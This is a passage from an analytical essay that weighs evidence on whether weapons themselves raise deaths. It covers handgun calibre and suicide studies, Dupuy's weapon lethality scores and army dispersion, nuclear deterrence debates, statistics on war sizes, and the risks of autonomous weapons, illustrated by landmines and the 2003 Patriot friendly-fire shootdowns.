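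"Almost" is needed because 367 cases are too few to rule out moderate differences. The estimates linked larger calibres with more head and neck wounds, though chance could easily explain this. In *New York Times Resurrects Flawed Study* (2019), the NRA's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, makes the related objection that the main model leaves out the number and location of wounds. This would distort the result only if the number or location of wounds varied with calibre, and Braga and Cook found no clear sign that they did. Shooters who use larger calibres might still differ in skill or determination in ways that police files do not record.

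NRA-ILA also says that the main finding is obvious to any middle school physics student, since larger bullets generally do more damage. In saying so, it concedes that the weapon affects whether a victim dies. The remaining dispute is about how large the effect is and whether a law could make use of it. NRA-ILA thinks that controls on "Saturday Night Specials", small, usually low-calibre handguns, probably led criminals to carry larger calibres. The lawyer Don Kates, in *Gun Control*, warned similarly that homicides could rise if attackers replaced handguns with rifles and shotguns. Both are good warnings about badly designed laws, and both depend on the assumption that some weapons kill more people than others.

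Experts disagree about how much substitution to expect. Braga and Cook cite a RAND survey that asked gun-policy experts what share of the firearm homicides prevented by a policy would happen anyway by other means. The median answer was 90 percent among experts who favoured permissive laws and 20 percent among those who favoured restrictive ones. The calibre study makes the 90 percent estimate harder to believe for street shootings, but it does not measure substitution directly, because every attacker in it had a gun.

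### Handguns and suicide in California

Suicide provides a more direct test because researchers can count deaths by every method and see whether deaths by other methods rise when one becomes scarce. There is also no opponent who could fight back.

*Handgun Ownership and Suicide in California* (Studdert, Zhang et al., 2020) followed 26.3 million registered voters aged 21 or over who had no record of owning a handgun. California requires nearly all lawful transfers to go through licensed dealers, who report them to the state, so the researchers could link purchases to death records for up to 12 years. During that time, 676,425 of the voters acquired a handgun. Across the whole group, 17,894 people died by suicide, 6,691 of them with a firearm.

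Men who owned handguns died by suicide at 3.34 times the rate of men who did not, and for women the ratio was 7.16. Firearm suicides accounted for the difference. For suicide by other methods, the ratio was 1.01 for women and 0.64 for men. Some male owners may have used a gun in place of another method, which could explain the lower ratio for men. But on the unadjusted rates, male owners had about 38 more firearm suicides per 100,000 person-years than non-owners and only about 3 fewer suicides by other methods. Even if substitution explained all of that shortfall, it would offset less than a tenth of the excess.

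The most serious problem is that some people may buy guns in order to die. The timing suggests that some do. California makes buyers wait ten days to take a handgun home. From the end of that wait to the thirtieth day after purchase, the firearm suicide rate among owners was about 100 times that of non-owners. But these early deaths made up only 14 percent of firearm suicides among owners, and 52 percent came more than a year after the purchase. It seems unlikely that most of this last group bought their guns to kill themselves.

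Studdert and colleagues could not adjust for mental illness, but they point to national surveys that found similar rates of depression and suicidal thoughts in people with and without guns. They also calculated that a hidden difference could explain the whole association only if it were very strong, for example if it multiplied the risk of suicide by six and were six times as common among gun owners. Owners did not have higher rates of death from lung cancer or alcoholic liver disease, as would be expected if they smoked or drank more. Confounding may still explain some of the association.

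The effect also has a plausible explanation. Many suicide attempts are impulsive, and most people who survive one do not later die by suicide. According to *Evidence for Public Policies to Prevent Suicide Death in the United States*, about 90 percent of attempts with a firearm are fatal, a far higher share than for the other methods it compares. So deaths could fall even if everyone without a gun tried another method.

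### The Israeli army's weekend rule

An army can change its soldiers' access to guns by order, which removes much of the problem of who chooses to buy them. Israeli soldiers used to take their rifles home at weekends, but in 2006 the army began requiring them to leave the rifles on base. *Decrease in suicide rates after a change of policy* (Lubin, Werbeloff and colleagues, 2010) found that the army's suicide rate then fell by 40 percent. The *Other Lethal Means Reduction Studies Bibliography*, compiled by Means Matter, a suicide-prevention project at Harvard, gives the periods compared as 2003–2005 and 2007–2008. About 90 percent of the suicides in the earlier period had involved firearms.

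Most of the fall was in firearm suicides at weekends, and the weekday rate did not change significantly. Eyal Fruchter, the army's former chief psychiatrist, told Think Global Health that at the time the army also trained soldiers to recognise a comrade in trouble, sent more mental health officers into the field and investigated each death faster. Those measures would be expected to help on weekdays too. Fruchter attributes a fall of about 30 percent to the weapons rule alone. Neither percentage is precise, because there were few deaths and only two years of data after the change, but the concentration of the fall at weekends is hard to explain unless access to rifles mattered.

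Switzerland is a second case. Swiss soldiers keep their army guns at home, and a 2003 reform halved the number of soldiers. *Change in suicide rates in Switzerland before and after firearm restriction* (2013) compared men aged 18 to 43, whom the reform affected, with people it did not affect. The comparison groups showed no significant change in suicide (Psychiatric News, 2013). Railway suicides rose a little after the reform, but the researchers found no significant overall increase to suggest that people were turning to other methods. The Israeli programme began in a bad year, so some of the later improvement might have happened anyway. The Swiss reform had nothing to do with suicide prevention, so the army did not time it to follow such a year.

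The Israeli rule of leaving army rifles on base would probably do much less to prevent suicide among American soldiers, because it only helps if soldiers don't have another gun at home. In a study of suicides in the US Army, *Association of Firearm Ownership, Use, Accessibility, and Storage Practices With Suicide Risk*, 58 of the 61 soldiers who died by firearm used a gun the army had not issued.

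### Kleck's objection

The calibre study covers only people who had already been shot. Gary Kleck, the criminologist who has done most to challenge this research, also looks at what happens earlier. In *Effects of Weaponry on Human Violence*, Kleck and McElrath (1991) used American crime surveys and homicide records to study separately whether a threat becomes an attack, whether the attack injures anyone, and whether the injured person dies. They found that guns made death more likely once someone was injured, but made attacks and injuries less likely. A robber with a gun may not need to hurt anyone, and shots often miss.

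These effects could cancel out, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose 1,000 people threaten someone with a knife, half of them attack, half of the attacks cause an injury, and 2 percent of the injured die. That makes 5 deaths. Then suppose 1,000 people threaten someone with a gun. Only a quarter attack and only one in five attacks injures anyone, but 10 percent of the injured die. That also makes 5 deaths, although a gunshot wound in this example is five times as deadly as a knife wound.

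This is a better argument for the causal claim than Wolfgang's, because it doesn't require attackers to be determined. But the evidence that guns discourage attacks is disputed. Crime surveys don't record what the offender wanted, and a robber who threatens a shopkeeper with a gun may have been less intent on hurting anyone than a man who grabs a kitchen knife in a quarrel. *Weapons Effects and Individual Intent* (2002) tried to deal with this by interviewing more than 700 offenders about violent incidents and incidents where they had avoided violence, including whether they had meant to do harm. Contrary to Kleck and McElrath, it found that attacks were more likely when the offender had a gun. Offenders' memories are not very reliable, but the interviews provide information about intent that the surveys lack.

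Kleck, who has written about defensive gun use since the 1980s, also argues that armed victims can interrupt or deter crimes, so taking guns away could cause deaths as well as prevent them. Neither the Boston study nor the California study can settle this. Boston police files don't include shootings that a victim's gun prevented. In California, handgun owners had lower overall mortality than non-owners, but Studdert and colleagues attribute that mainly to fewer deaths from common diseases such as cancer and heart disease, which have no clear connection with owning a gun.

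### Does seeing a weapon make people aggressive?

Guns might also lead to more attacks by changing the mood of people who see them. In 1967 the psychologists Leonard Berkowitz and Anthony LePage reported that angry students gave another person more electric shocks when guns were nearby. Psychologists call this the weapons effect. If it were strong outside the laboratory, it would support Verbeek's view that a gun changes a situation before anyone fires. But other researchers had trouble reproducing the result, and Arnold Buss and colleagues failed to do so in 1972.

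*Effects of weapons on aggressive thoughts* (Benjamin, Kepes and Bushman, 2018) combined 151 estimates from 78 studies with 7,668 participants. On average, the presence of weapons increased aggressive thoughts, hostile interpretations of other people and aggressive behaviour, but not angry feelings. Some of these averages did not hold up when the researchers allowed for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results more often than failures. The paper also had errors, and its journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (November 2017) after the paper first appeared online. Arlin Benjamin, the lead author, told Retraction Watch that readers should use "considerably more caution" about the effects on behaviour.

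The effect on thoughts looks more secure. PsyPost's *Study finds guns automatically prime aggressive thoughts* (2019) describes a later experiment by Brad Bushman in which photographs of people holding guns prompted aggressive thoughts whether the person was a police officer, a civilian or a criminal. But an aggressive thought in a laboratory is very different from shooting someone. The case against the causal claim is stronger without the weapons effect, because the calibre and suicide studies do not depend on it.

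### What gun laws have done

Even if guns raise the number of deaths, a particular gun law may not lower it. In January, RAND (2026) published the fifth and last scheduled edition of its review, *The Science of Gun Policy*, which covers 18 types of policy and draws on 207 studies, up from 67 in the first edition. RAND is now more confident that permit-to-purchase laws, which require buyers to get a permit first, may reduce both firearm homicides and total homicides. The result for total homicides matters more here because if everyone who could not get a gun killed with something else, firearm homicides would fall but the total would not.

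Permit-to-purchase laws, though, regulate buyers and do not ban any kind of gun, so the evidence that they work counts against the causal claim but not the policy claim. The same is true of some findings in the third edition. According to The Trace (2023), the edition found supportive evidence that laws to keep guns away from children reduce deaths and injuries among them, and that "stand your ground" laws, which govern when a person may use force, increase violence.

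RAND also found that household gun ownership is associated with 60 percent of the variation in suicide rates between American states. This fits the California results, but states differ in many other ways, and Alaska and Colorado have considerably higher suicide rates than states with similar gun ownership. There is still little rigorous research on the effects of many gun policies. RAND's *Evidence About Effects of Gun Policies Grows* (2023) warned that a lack of good evidence for a policy does not mean the policy is ineffective.

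### From quarrels to armies

The physical finding that a more powerful projectile is more likely to kill the person it hits is the one that applies best to war. In the identity for counting deaths, it concerns deaths per engagement. The firearms evidence is a weaker guide to the number of engagements, because a state plans its attacks, unlike a drunk man in a bar. If it lacks one weapon, it can buy another or change its plan. A soldier's despair may pass during a weekend away from his rifle, but a government's reasons for war seldom disappear that quickly. Zimring expected gangland killers to find substitutes for guns, and one should expect the same of states.

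Armies also fight people who are armed, which can make the choice of weapon more important. Wolfgang made his exception for killings between criminals and police, and Zimring thought that a gun's range mattered most against such targets. A man who could kill his neighbour with a kitchen knife would have little chance of killing a soldier 200 metares away with it. But soldiers who face a deadlier weapon can learn to take cover from it or acquire it themselves, so its effect on its first victims may not reliably predict its effect over a whole war.

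Armies also choose their weapons deliberately, so historians will rarely find a case where the choice of weapon was as close to random as the calibres in Boston. A general may use heavy artillery because he expects a hard battle, and in that case the heavy losses he expects are partly why he used it.

None of these studies compared weapons with different degrees of autonomy. They compared more powerful guns with less powerful ones, or people who have a gun with people who don't. In both the Boston and California studies, a person fired the gun. A weapon that selects its own targets could differ from these guns in how often it attacks and whom it hits by mistake.

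## Whether more powerful weapons have made war deadlier

In Boston, people shot with larger bullets were more likely to die, but they had no chance to prepare for a particular calibre. Soldiers do prepare for the weapons they face, which have become thousands of times more powerful over the past four centuries. People still chose nearly all the targets during that time, so military history can show the effect of capability when autonomy hardly changes.

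### Scoring weapons from the sword to the bomb

Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel and military historian, tried to put a number on how deadly each weapon was. He did so for the US Army in the Historical Evaluation and Research Organization's *Historical Trends Related to Weapon Lethality* (1964). For most weapons, his "theoretical lethality index" is the product of six numbers:

**score = strikes per hour × targets per strike × effect of a hit × range factor × accuracy × reliability**

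The effect of a hit is the chance that it puts someone out of action. The range factor is 1 plus the square root of the range in thousands of yards, so a gun that reaches 4,000 yards gets a factor of 3. To count the targets per strike, Dupuy imagined men packed together, one to every four square feet. A sword or a bullet can hit only one of them, but a shell can hit everyone inside its burst.

The American 105 mm howitzer, for example, could fire 100 rounds an hour. Each shell burst over 6,750 square feet, enough room for about 1,690 packed men. Dupuy assumed that every hit was disabling, so he set the effect at 1. The range of 12,000 yards gives a factor of 1 + √12, or 4.46, and he put accuracy at 0.9 and reliability at 0.95. The score is 100 × 1,690 × 1 × 4.46 × 0.9 × 0.95, or about 644,000. For a sword, he assumed 100 blows an hour and that one in five disables somebody, which gives a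 score of 20.

| Weapon | Score |
|---|---|
| Sword or pike | 20 |
| Longbow | 34 |
| Arquebus (an early gun) | 10 |
| 18th-century flintlock musket | 47 |
| Mid-19th-century rifle | 154 |
| Springfield magazine rifle, 1903 | 778 |
| First World War machine gun | 12,730 |
| 105 mm howitzer | 644,000 |
| Second World War fighter-bomber | 3,037,900 |
| One-megaton nuclear bomb | 661,500,000 |

For tanks and aircraft, Dupuy added up the scores of the weapons on board, multiplied the total by the square root of the speed in miles per hour, and added a bonus for surviving hits. The fighter-bomber's guns and bombs total 151,000. He multiplied that by 20, the square root of its speed of 400 miles an hour, and added a bonus of 17,900.

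Many of these inputs are guesses. Dupuy admitted that he had set the range formula "somewhat arbitrarily and intuitively". Each weapon is also scored against the same enormous imaginary crowd, in which each person has four square feet. The nuclear bomb's score is the number of people in that crowd its blast would catch. Real soldiers stopped standing in crowds, so the scores are not forecasts of deaths.

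### How armies spread out

Dupuy next added up the scores of all the weapons in a typical force of 100,000 men and compared the total with the area the force occupied. He calculated the areas for the two earlier wars from battle records and took those for the World Wars from an article by another officer, William Stewart. The last column shows the area divided by the score.

| Force of 100,000 men | Total score (millions) | Area (square miles) | Square miles per million points |
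|---|---|---|---|
| Napoleonic Wars | 5.5 | 8.05 | 1.46 |
| American Civil War | 14.3 | 10.3 | 0.72 |
| First World War | 232.8 | 140 | 0.60 |
| Second World War | 1,280.5 | 1,727 | 1.35 |

From Napoleon's time to the Second World War, the total score rose about 233-fold and the area the troops occupied rose about 215-fold. If Napoleon's men had been spread evenly over their eight square miles, the burst of one 105 mm shell would have covered three of them. In the Second World War formation, it would have taken about 70 shells landing at random to cover one man. The difference is still very large after allowing for the fact that gunners aim and soldiers cluster towards the front.

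The American Civil War and the First World War have much lower figures in the last column. Dupuy thought that commanders in both wars had not yet learned to fight with or against the new weapons, and that this helped to explain the heavy losses and the stalemate. He proposed that a force should occupy at least as many square miles as its own score in millions, while staying close enough together for its reserves to reach any part of the area within about four hours. An army on foot can't meet both conditions once its weapons are powerful enough. In the First World War, soldiers stood too close together to be safe from the guns but too far apart for reserves to arrive in time.

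Dupuy thought that soldiers spread out because they were afraid. In a 1989 paper quoted in the Dupuy Institute's *Human Factors In Warfare* (2017), he wrote that the one basic reason for dispersal was to reduce the effect of firepower on troops. He believed that dispersal had more than made up for the greater power of weapons. According to the Dupuy Institute's *Attrition In Future Land Combat* (2018), the average share of an army lost per day of battle has fallen since 1600, except in the Napoleonic Wars and the American Civil War. In a 1987 book that the institute also quotes, Dupuy noted that loss rates in the 1973 Arab-Israeli War were similar to those in intense battles of the Second World War, and that both were lower than those in the First World War.

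Christopher Lawrence, who heads the Dupuy Institute, tested this on a database of 605 engagements in *The Effects Of Dispersion On Combat* (2017). He found the fall in daily losses but dated it later. Losses stayed roughly level from the 1600s to the Napoleonic Wars, then dropped steadily until the Arab-Israeli wars. Daily losses were also lower in the American Civil War than in the Napoleonic Wars, although soldiers stood about as close together along the front in both. Something besides dispersal must have protected the Civil War soldiers, and Lawrence suggests longer firing ranges and better use of cover.

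Lawrence tried to find a formula linking dispersal to casualties but could not get one to fit, and two other analysts he asked had not found a link either. His results support the general idea that soldiers became harder to hit as weapons improved, but not Dupuy's conversion rate between points and square miles, which Dupuy's own team called crude and tentative.

### What a falling daily rate leaves out

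More people can die in a war even when the daily casualty rate is lower. Lawrence warns that after about 1900 battles merged into continuous fighting along a front, so analysts had to decide how long each one lasted. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100,000 men fight for one day and 15 percent of them, or 15,000, become casualties. A century later, a million men fight for 100 days and lose 0.5 percent a day, with replacements filling the gaps. That makes 500,000 casualties, about 33 times as many, at one-thirtieth of the daily rate.

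Bigger armies also tend to lose a smaller percentage of their men whatever weapons they face. Dupuy's study reproduces figures from the historian Theodore Dodge on hard-fought battles between 1630 and 1811. Forces of 8,000 to 9,000 men lost about 18 percent killed and wounded, while forces of more than 130,000 lost about 10 percent. Armies grew over the centuries, so their larger size may explain some of the fall in casualty rates that Dupuy attributed to dispersal.

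The daily rate also leaves out civilians, because it is a ratio of losses to troops. Soldiers can respond to more powerful weapons by spreading out, and a corps can cover 1,700 square miles. Cities can't disperse this way, so their residents were still living close together when bombers and long-range guns reached them.

Even for soldiers, the falling rate doesn't show that weapons made little difference to how many died, which the causal claim requires. Soldiers in 1944 spread out because their enemies' weapons would have killed huge numbers of them if they had stood in lines, and spreading out kept losses down. If their enemies had carried only muskets, the same scattered formation would have lost hardly anyone.

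### Methods and equipment

Dupuy concluded that ideas about how to use weapons had usually mattered more than the weapons themselves. Swiss infantry dominated European battlefields for a century with a pike almost identical to one the Macedonians had used. The German army surprised its opponents in 1918 and again in 1940 using only familiar equipment. The Historical Evaluation and Research Organization estimated that armies usually took about 20 years after first adopting a new weapon to make full use of it. It counted a drop in an army's own casualties as one sign that the army had mastered a weapon.

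The political scientist Stephen Biddle took this argument further in *Military Power* (2004). He argued that since the last years of the First World War, armies have survived modern firepower by using what he calls the modern system. Soldiers use cover and concealment, spread out, and move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover. Defenders hold reserves well behind the front. An army that does this well loses far fewer people to the same weapons than one that does it badly.

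Biddle (2023), in *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine*, applied the argument to the war in Ukraine and described the changes as evolutionary. According to a summary by SIWPS, Columbia University's institute for war and peace studies, he argued that both sides' equipment was often very new, but they had already adapted to it in ways that greatly reduced its effect, and the results looked more like those of the World Wars than like a revolution.

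Drones have since become much more important. ChinaTalk's *Ukraine's Drone War*, a later discussion with the military analyst Rob Lee and *The Economist*'s defence editor Shashank Joshi, attributes 80 percent of casualties in Ukraine to them. A weapon can cause most of the casualties in a war without raising the total, so this figure alone does not show that Biddle is wrong. Dupuy's study includes a sample of 144,000 American Civil War casualties with a recorded cause, and the new cone-shaped rifle bullet accounted for 75 percent of them. Yet armies lost almost the same percentage of their men in the average battle as they had in the Napoleonic Wars. The rifle's longer range kept the two sides further apart, so cannon did much less damage than before.

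Drones may likewise have taken over work that artillery used to do, so finding out whether they have made the war deadlier would require estimating how many people would have died without them. However, drones may be harder to adapt to than shells. Spreading out protects soldiers from explosions that land more or less at random, but it does much less against a pilot who can see one man and steer an explosive into his trench. If soldiers find no good defense against this, Biddle's argument will fit drones less well than it fitted earlier weapons.

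### Weapons too terrible to use

Inventors have often hoped that deadlier weapons would save lives. Richard Gatling, who patented his hand-cranked machine gun during the American Civil War, wrote in an 1877 letter that he had watched troops leave for the front and come back sick, wounded or dead. He reasoned that if one man with a machine could do as much as a hundred, governments would need smaller armies and fewer men would be exposed to battle and disease. The peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner recalled Alfred Nobel, the inventor of dynamite, telling her that his factories might end war sooner than her peace congresses. He thought that civilised nations would recoil and send their troops home once two armies could destroy each other in a second.

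Gatling's hope failed in the First World War. On Dupuy's index, one machine gun of that war was worth about 270 flintlock muskets, well beyond the hundred men Gatling had imagined. Governments could have sent far fewer soldiers, but they raised enormous armies and gave them machine guns as well. Dupuy's typical American corps of 100,000 men had 4,000 of them. A government wants to be stronger than its enemy, so if both sides have machine guns, neither can safely shrink its army.

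Nobel's hope took longer to test because no weapon of his time could destroy an army in a second. Nuclear weapons later came close to doing so. Even Dupuy, who thought weapons rarely changed anything without new methods, made an exception for them. In his 1964 study, he credited their mere existence with balancing a much larger communist ground force in Europe.

Kenneth Waltz, a theorist of international relations, made the fullest case for this kind of peace in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better* (1981). He argued that leaders start ordinary wars because they can persuade themselves that they will win with bearable losses, and they often learn too late that they were wrong. Nuclear weapons make this mistake less likely. A leader thinking of attacking a nuclear power doesn't need to predict how the campaign would go to see that a handful of surviving warheads could destroy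 his cities. Waltz thought that even rash leaders would understand this, so a slow spread of nuclear weapons to more countries might make war less likely.

The record partly supports Nobel. The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, despite several severe crises. But countries kept the armies that Nobel had expected them to disband, and nuclear powers went on fighting countries without nuclear weapons. India and Pakistan fought a small war at Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear bombs. Critics of deterrence cite this war because nuclear weapons did not prevent it, while defenders note that it stayed small.

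Scott Sagan, a political scientist, objected that Waltz had treated states as single, careful people. The organisations that control nuclear weapons follow routines, hide mistakes and pursue their own interests. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan searched American military records for accidents and near misses, including false alarms. He found that the Air Force had test-fired a long-range missile from a California base during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Officers had scheduled the test before the crisis and went ahead with it, although other missiles at the base by then carried nuclear warheads.

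Another of his cases shows how a safety measure can create a new danger. The Air Force kept a bomber flying near its radar station at Thule in Greenland so that, if contact with the station was lost, the crew could report whether it was still there. In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed a few miles from the base, carrying four hydrogen bombs. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. If there had been one, or if the bomber had hit the station, commanders in America might have concluded that the Soviet Union had begun an attack by destroying the radar.

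Waltz could answer that none of these accidents led to war, and that fear makes both leaders and organisations careful. But his argument is about leaders who choose whether to attack. It gives much less reason to expect that a tired crew, a faulty part or a badly timed test will never start a war that no leader wanted. Judging whether nuclear weapons have saved lives overall means weighing the wars they prevent against the size of the war they might cause.

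### A rarer and larger war

As a hypothetical example, suppose that without a terrible weapon there is a 10 percent chance per decade of a war that kills 100,000 people. The expected toll is 0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000 deaths per decade. With the weapon, leaders are more careful and the chance falls to 2 percent, but the war would kill 10 million. The expected toll is then 0.02 × 10,000,000 = 200,000 deaths per decade, which is twenty times higher even though war is five times less likely.

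In this example the war is 100 times larger, so the weapon saves lives on average only if it makes war more than 100 times rarer, which means a chance below 0.1 percent per decade. Waltz could say that the chance of nuclear war is lower than that, and that would be consistent with the arithmetic.

Experience won't settle the question soon. In the seventy-odd years since the Korean War ended in 1953, no two great powers have fought a major war against each other. With the invented figures, the chance of seven decades without such a war is 0.9⁷, or 48 percent, without the weapon and 0.98⁷, or 87 percent, with it. So we would expect a long peace in the world with the higher expected toll, and people living there could easily conclude that the weapon had made them safe.

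Seventy quiet years are also weak evidence of whether the chance of the larger war is 2 percent per decade or far lower. If it were 0.05 percent, low enough for the weapon to save lives, seven quiet decades would be nearly certain. At 2 percent they would still be 87 percent likely, which is too close to tell which figure is right. At that rate, the chance of unbroken peace would fall below one in twenty only after nearly 1,500 years.

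### What the record of past wars can show

Statisticians have looked for trends in real wars, most of which killed far fewer than ten million people. The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson found in the mid-twentieth century that the sizes of wars roughly follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than on a bell curve. Aaron Clauset's *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019) confirmed the pattern for wars between states from 1823 to 2003, but only for those with at least 7,061 battle deaths.

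Clauset's estimates imply that the share of wars above a given size is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of that size. Out of 100 wars with at least 10,000 battle deaths, one would expect about 32 to reach 100,000, ten to reach a million and three to reach ten million. The few largest wars account for most of the deaths.

In his 2018 paper on trends in the severity of wars, Clauset asked whether the relative peace since 1945 showed that the pattern of wars had changed. He simulated wars that began at a constant rate and whose sizes always followed the same statistical distribution. Quiet periods as long as the real one occurred often in the simulations. In *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, he calculated that the peace would have to last nearly 100 more years before it could be distinguished from chance. He acknowledged that this is partly because there are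 so few wars to study that any change is hard to detect.

The political scientist Bear Braumoeller reached a similar conclusion in *Only the Dead* (2019). He compared the number of conflicts with the number of opportunities for them, because the world now has more states that could fight each other. He found no long, steady fall in how readily states used force, and no sign that wars had become less likely to grow once started.

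In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker argued instead that war and other violence had declined, especially relative to the world's population, citing reasons such as trade, democracy and changing attitudes. He gave nuclear weapons little of the credit. His readers can fairly object that Clauset's test uses only dates and death tolls and leaves out such reasons, which can be good grounds to expect less war before enough years have passed to prove a decline. Clauset accepts that historians understand fairly well why the European powers stopped fighting one another, but says a full account must also include whatever makes war more likely.

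Weapons became much more powerful between 1823 and 2003. If more power made every war deadlier, wars should have tended to grow larger, yet Clauset found that one unchanging statistical law fits the sizes of wars throughout the period. This agrees with Dupuy's view that armies adapt, but it is weak evidence, because a sample too small to reveal a fall in the sizes of wars could also fail to reveal a rise. The figures also count only deaths in battle, although most of those who died in the Second World War were civilians, and the period contains no war in which both sides used nuclear weapons.

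### Average harm and the worst case

Greater capability is most likely to raise average harm when the targets can't adapt. People in cities are the clearest case, unless the attacker uses greater accuracy to spare them. Soldiers are nearly as exposed in the first years of a new weapon, before they have learned to protect themselves. Dupuy's 20 years is a rough guide to how long this may take, so a whole war can be fought before soldiers adapt.

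Once soldiers have adapted to more powerful weapons, their ordinary daily losses may stay the same or even fall. The extra power then matters mainly when this adaptation fails to protect them, as when troops bunch together on a road or a badly trained army fights a good one. The causal claim in the "people kill people" argument is strongest here, but only because armies took the weapons so seriously.

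Weapons that deter war may make an ordinary decade more peaceful but the worst possible decade far worse. The average number of deaths per decade falls only if the chance of war drops by a larger factor than the death toll of a war grows. If the chance drops by a smaller factor, the average rises, though most people may live their whole lives without seeing any sign of it.

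## When no person picks the target: errors, speed and repetition

In nearly all the battles Dupuy and Lawrence studied, people chose what to shoot at. The main exception is the anti-personnel mine, which armies have used long enough to show what happens when a weapon can keep attacking after everyone who might have stopped it has left.

In 2025, mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured 6,929 people, the most since 2020. This figure is from Landmine Monitor 2026, the yearly report of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, as summarised in the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). At least 1,955 of them died, according to The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). Civilians made up 84 percent of the casualties whose status was known, and half of the civilians of known age were children. Human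 Rights Watch's *landmines action needed to reinforce ban* (2025) reported 6,279 casualties in 2024, 90 percent of them civilians.

These totals are only a rough measure of what autonomy does. They include casualties from shells and bombs that someone aimed but that failed to explode at the time. The number of people who set off improvised mines is a better guide. It was 1,530, more than for any other type of device, according to Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026). The totals also don't show how many people would have died if the armies had used other weapons, for example by shelling a road instead of mining it.

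Casualties in Syria rose by more than half, to 1,602, because families went home after the Assad government fell at the end of 2024. Many of the mines had been laid for fighting that was now over. Most of the mines that hurt people were probably working as their makers intended.

### From activation to impact

A mine's maker decides in advance that its target will be anyone heavy enough to set off the fuse. A soldier then chooses where to lay the mine, which is usually the last decision anyone makes about it. The mine will still explode when someone steps on it, even if the soldiers have left and a family has returned to its fields.

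A weapon like this can hit the wrong person because its sensor makes an error, as when a drone's camera mistakes a tractor for a tank. It can also hit the wrong person when its sensor is right, because the target description is a poor guide to whom the user wanted to attack. For example, a mine set to go off under a soldier's weight will also go off under a farmer who weighs the same. A more accurate sensor might prevent the first kind of mistake, but not the second.

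The time between the last human decision and the impact varies widely between weapons. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) compares two that attack radars. The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes, so its crew has to fire it at a radar whose position they know or strongly suspect, and they can consider whether that radar is in the middle of a town. The Harpy, a loitering munition, can search for more than two and a half hours. Its operators need only a general idea of where radars may be, so they can consider only whether it is acceptable to attack radars in that area. Even if both weapons had the same seeker and warhead, the Harpy would have far more chances to come across a radar that its operators would have spared.

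Armies can also put more distance between the person and the decision by changing how they deliver an old weapon. A soldier who lays a mine by hand at least sees the path it lies on. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that Ukraine has used newly assembled anti-personnel mines, including types delivered by drone.

### How much damage a fault can do

Scharre, a defence analyst, wanted to know how the risk of an accident changes when no person approves each attack. He defines risk by the probability of a failure and by its consequences. The consequences depend on how much damage the weapon can do before somebody corrects it. A simplified version of his account is:

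**harm from a fault = wrong attacks per minute × minutes until someone stops it × harm per attack**

A weapon's ammunition limits how many wrong attacks it can make. Scharre imagines a radar-hunting drone that can strike several targets in one flight. Suppose, with invented figures, that it carries eight missiles, can fire one every two minutes, and has begun to mistake weather radars for military ones. If an operator must approve each shot, he may approve the first, see what it hit, and stop after one wrong attack. If he only supervises and needs five minutes to understand the problem, the drone fires immediately and again after two and four minutes, making three wrong attacks. If the enemy has jammed the radio link, the drone can fire all eight missiles. Twenty drones with the same fault could then make 160 wrong attacks.

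The effects of autonomy and capability multiply here, as in the identity for counting deaths. Scharre compares a small drone armed with a pistol to an intercontinental bomber carrying 40,000 pounds of bombs. Both could be fully autonomous, but a fault in the bomber could kill far more people.

He accepts that an autonomous weapon might fail less often than one under human control, but he is more worried about how large a failure could become. He said such weapons generally did not exist in 2016, and his paper contains no failure rates for them, so it can't show whether fewer failures would make up for larger ones. He drew his evidence from a highly automated weapon that the US Army had already used in war.

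### The Patriot shootdowns

The Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its radar and computer track and classify objects in the sky, and its missiles shoot them down. An operator must authorise each engagement in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the system fires unless an operator stops it.

At 2.48 in the morning on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. An American Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their screen showed the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, coming straight at them. The battery sent an electronic "identification friend or foe" (IFF) query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but got no answer. The crew had about a minute to decide. They fired, killing the pilot and navigator.

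The official findings, in the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), describe a long list of things that had gone wrong:

- The Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile covered models from all over the world and not only those that Iraq might have. They were so broad that an aircraft starting its descent could meet them.
- The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, of which its crew had no warning.
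- Coalition aircraft also used a simpler, unencrypted IFF code, but nobody had loaded those codes into the battery.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery, and so knew little about the other aircraft around them.
- The Army had trained its crews to react quickly and to trust the system. If this crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

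In the findings, the battery's "autonomous" operation means that it was working without a proper link to headquarters. The crew launched the missile themselves. The American investigation concluded that they had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Caplin (2004), a British defence minister, told Parliament that no single cause was to blame.

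Commanders responded by having the batteries keep their launchers on standby as an extra safeguard, so that nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to "ready". Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who first worked on the Patriot in the late 1970s, describes what happened next in *Patriot Wars*. On 2 April the system falsely detected an incoming ballistic missile, probably because of interference between radars. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". He wanted only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The missile switched on its seeker near the place where its target should have been, found an American F/A-18 there, and destroyed it, killing the pilot, Nathan White.

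An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer. Hawley thought this was unfair, because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, who had been a combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold them responsible, according to a newspaper report reproduced in the AI Incident Database.

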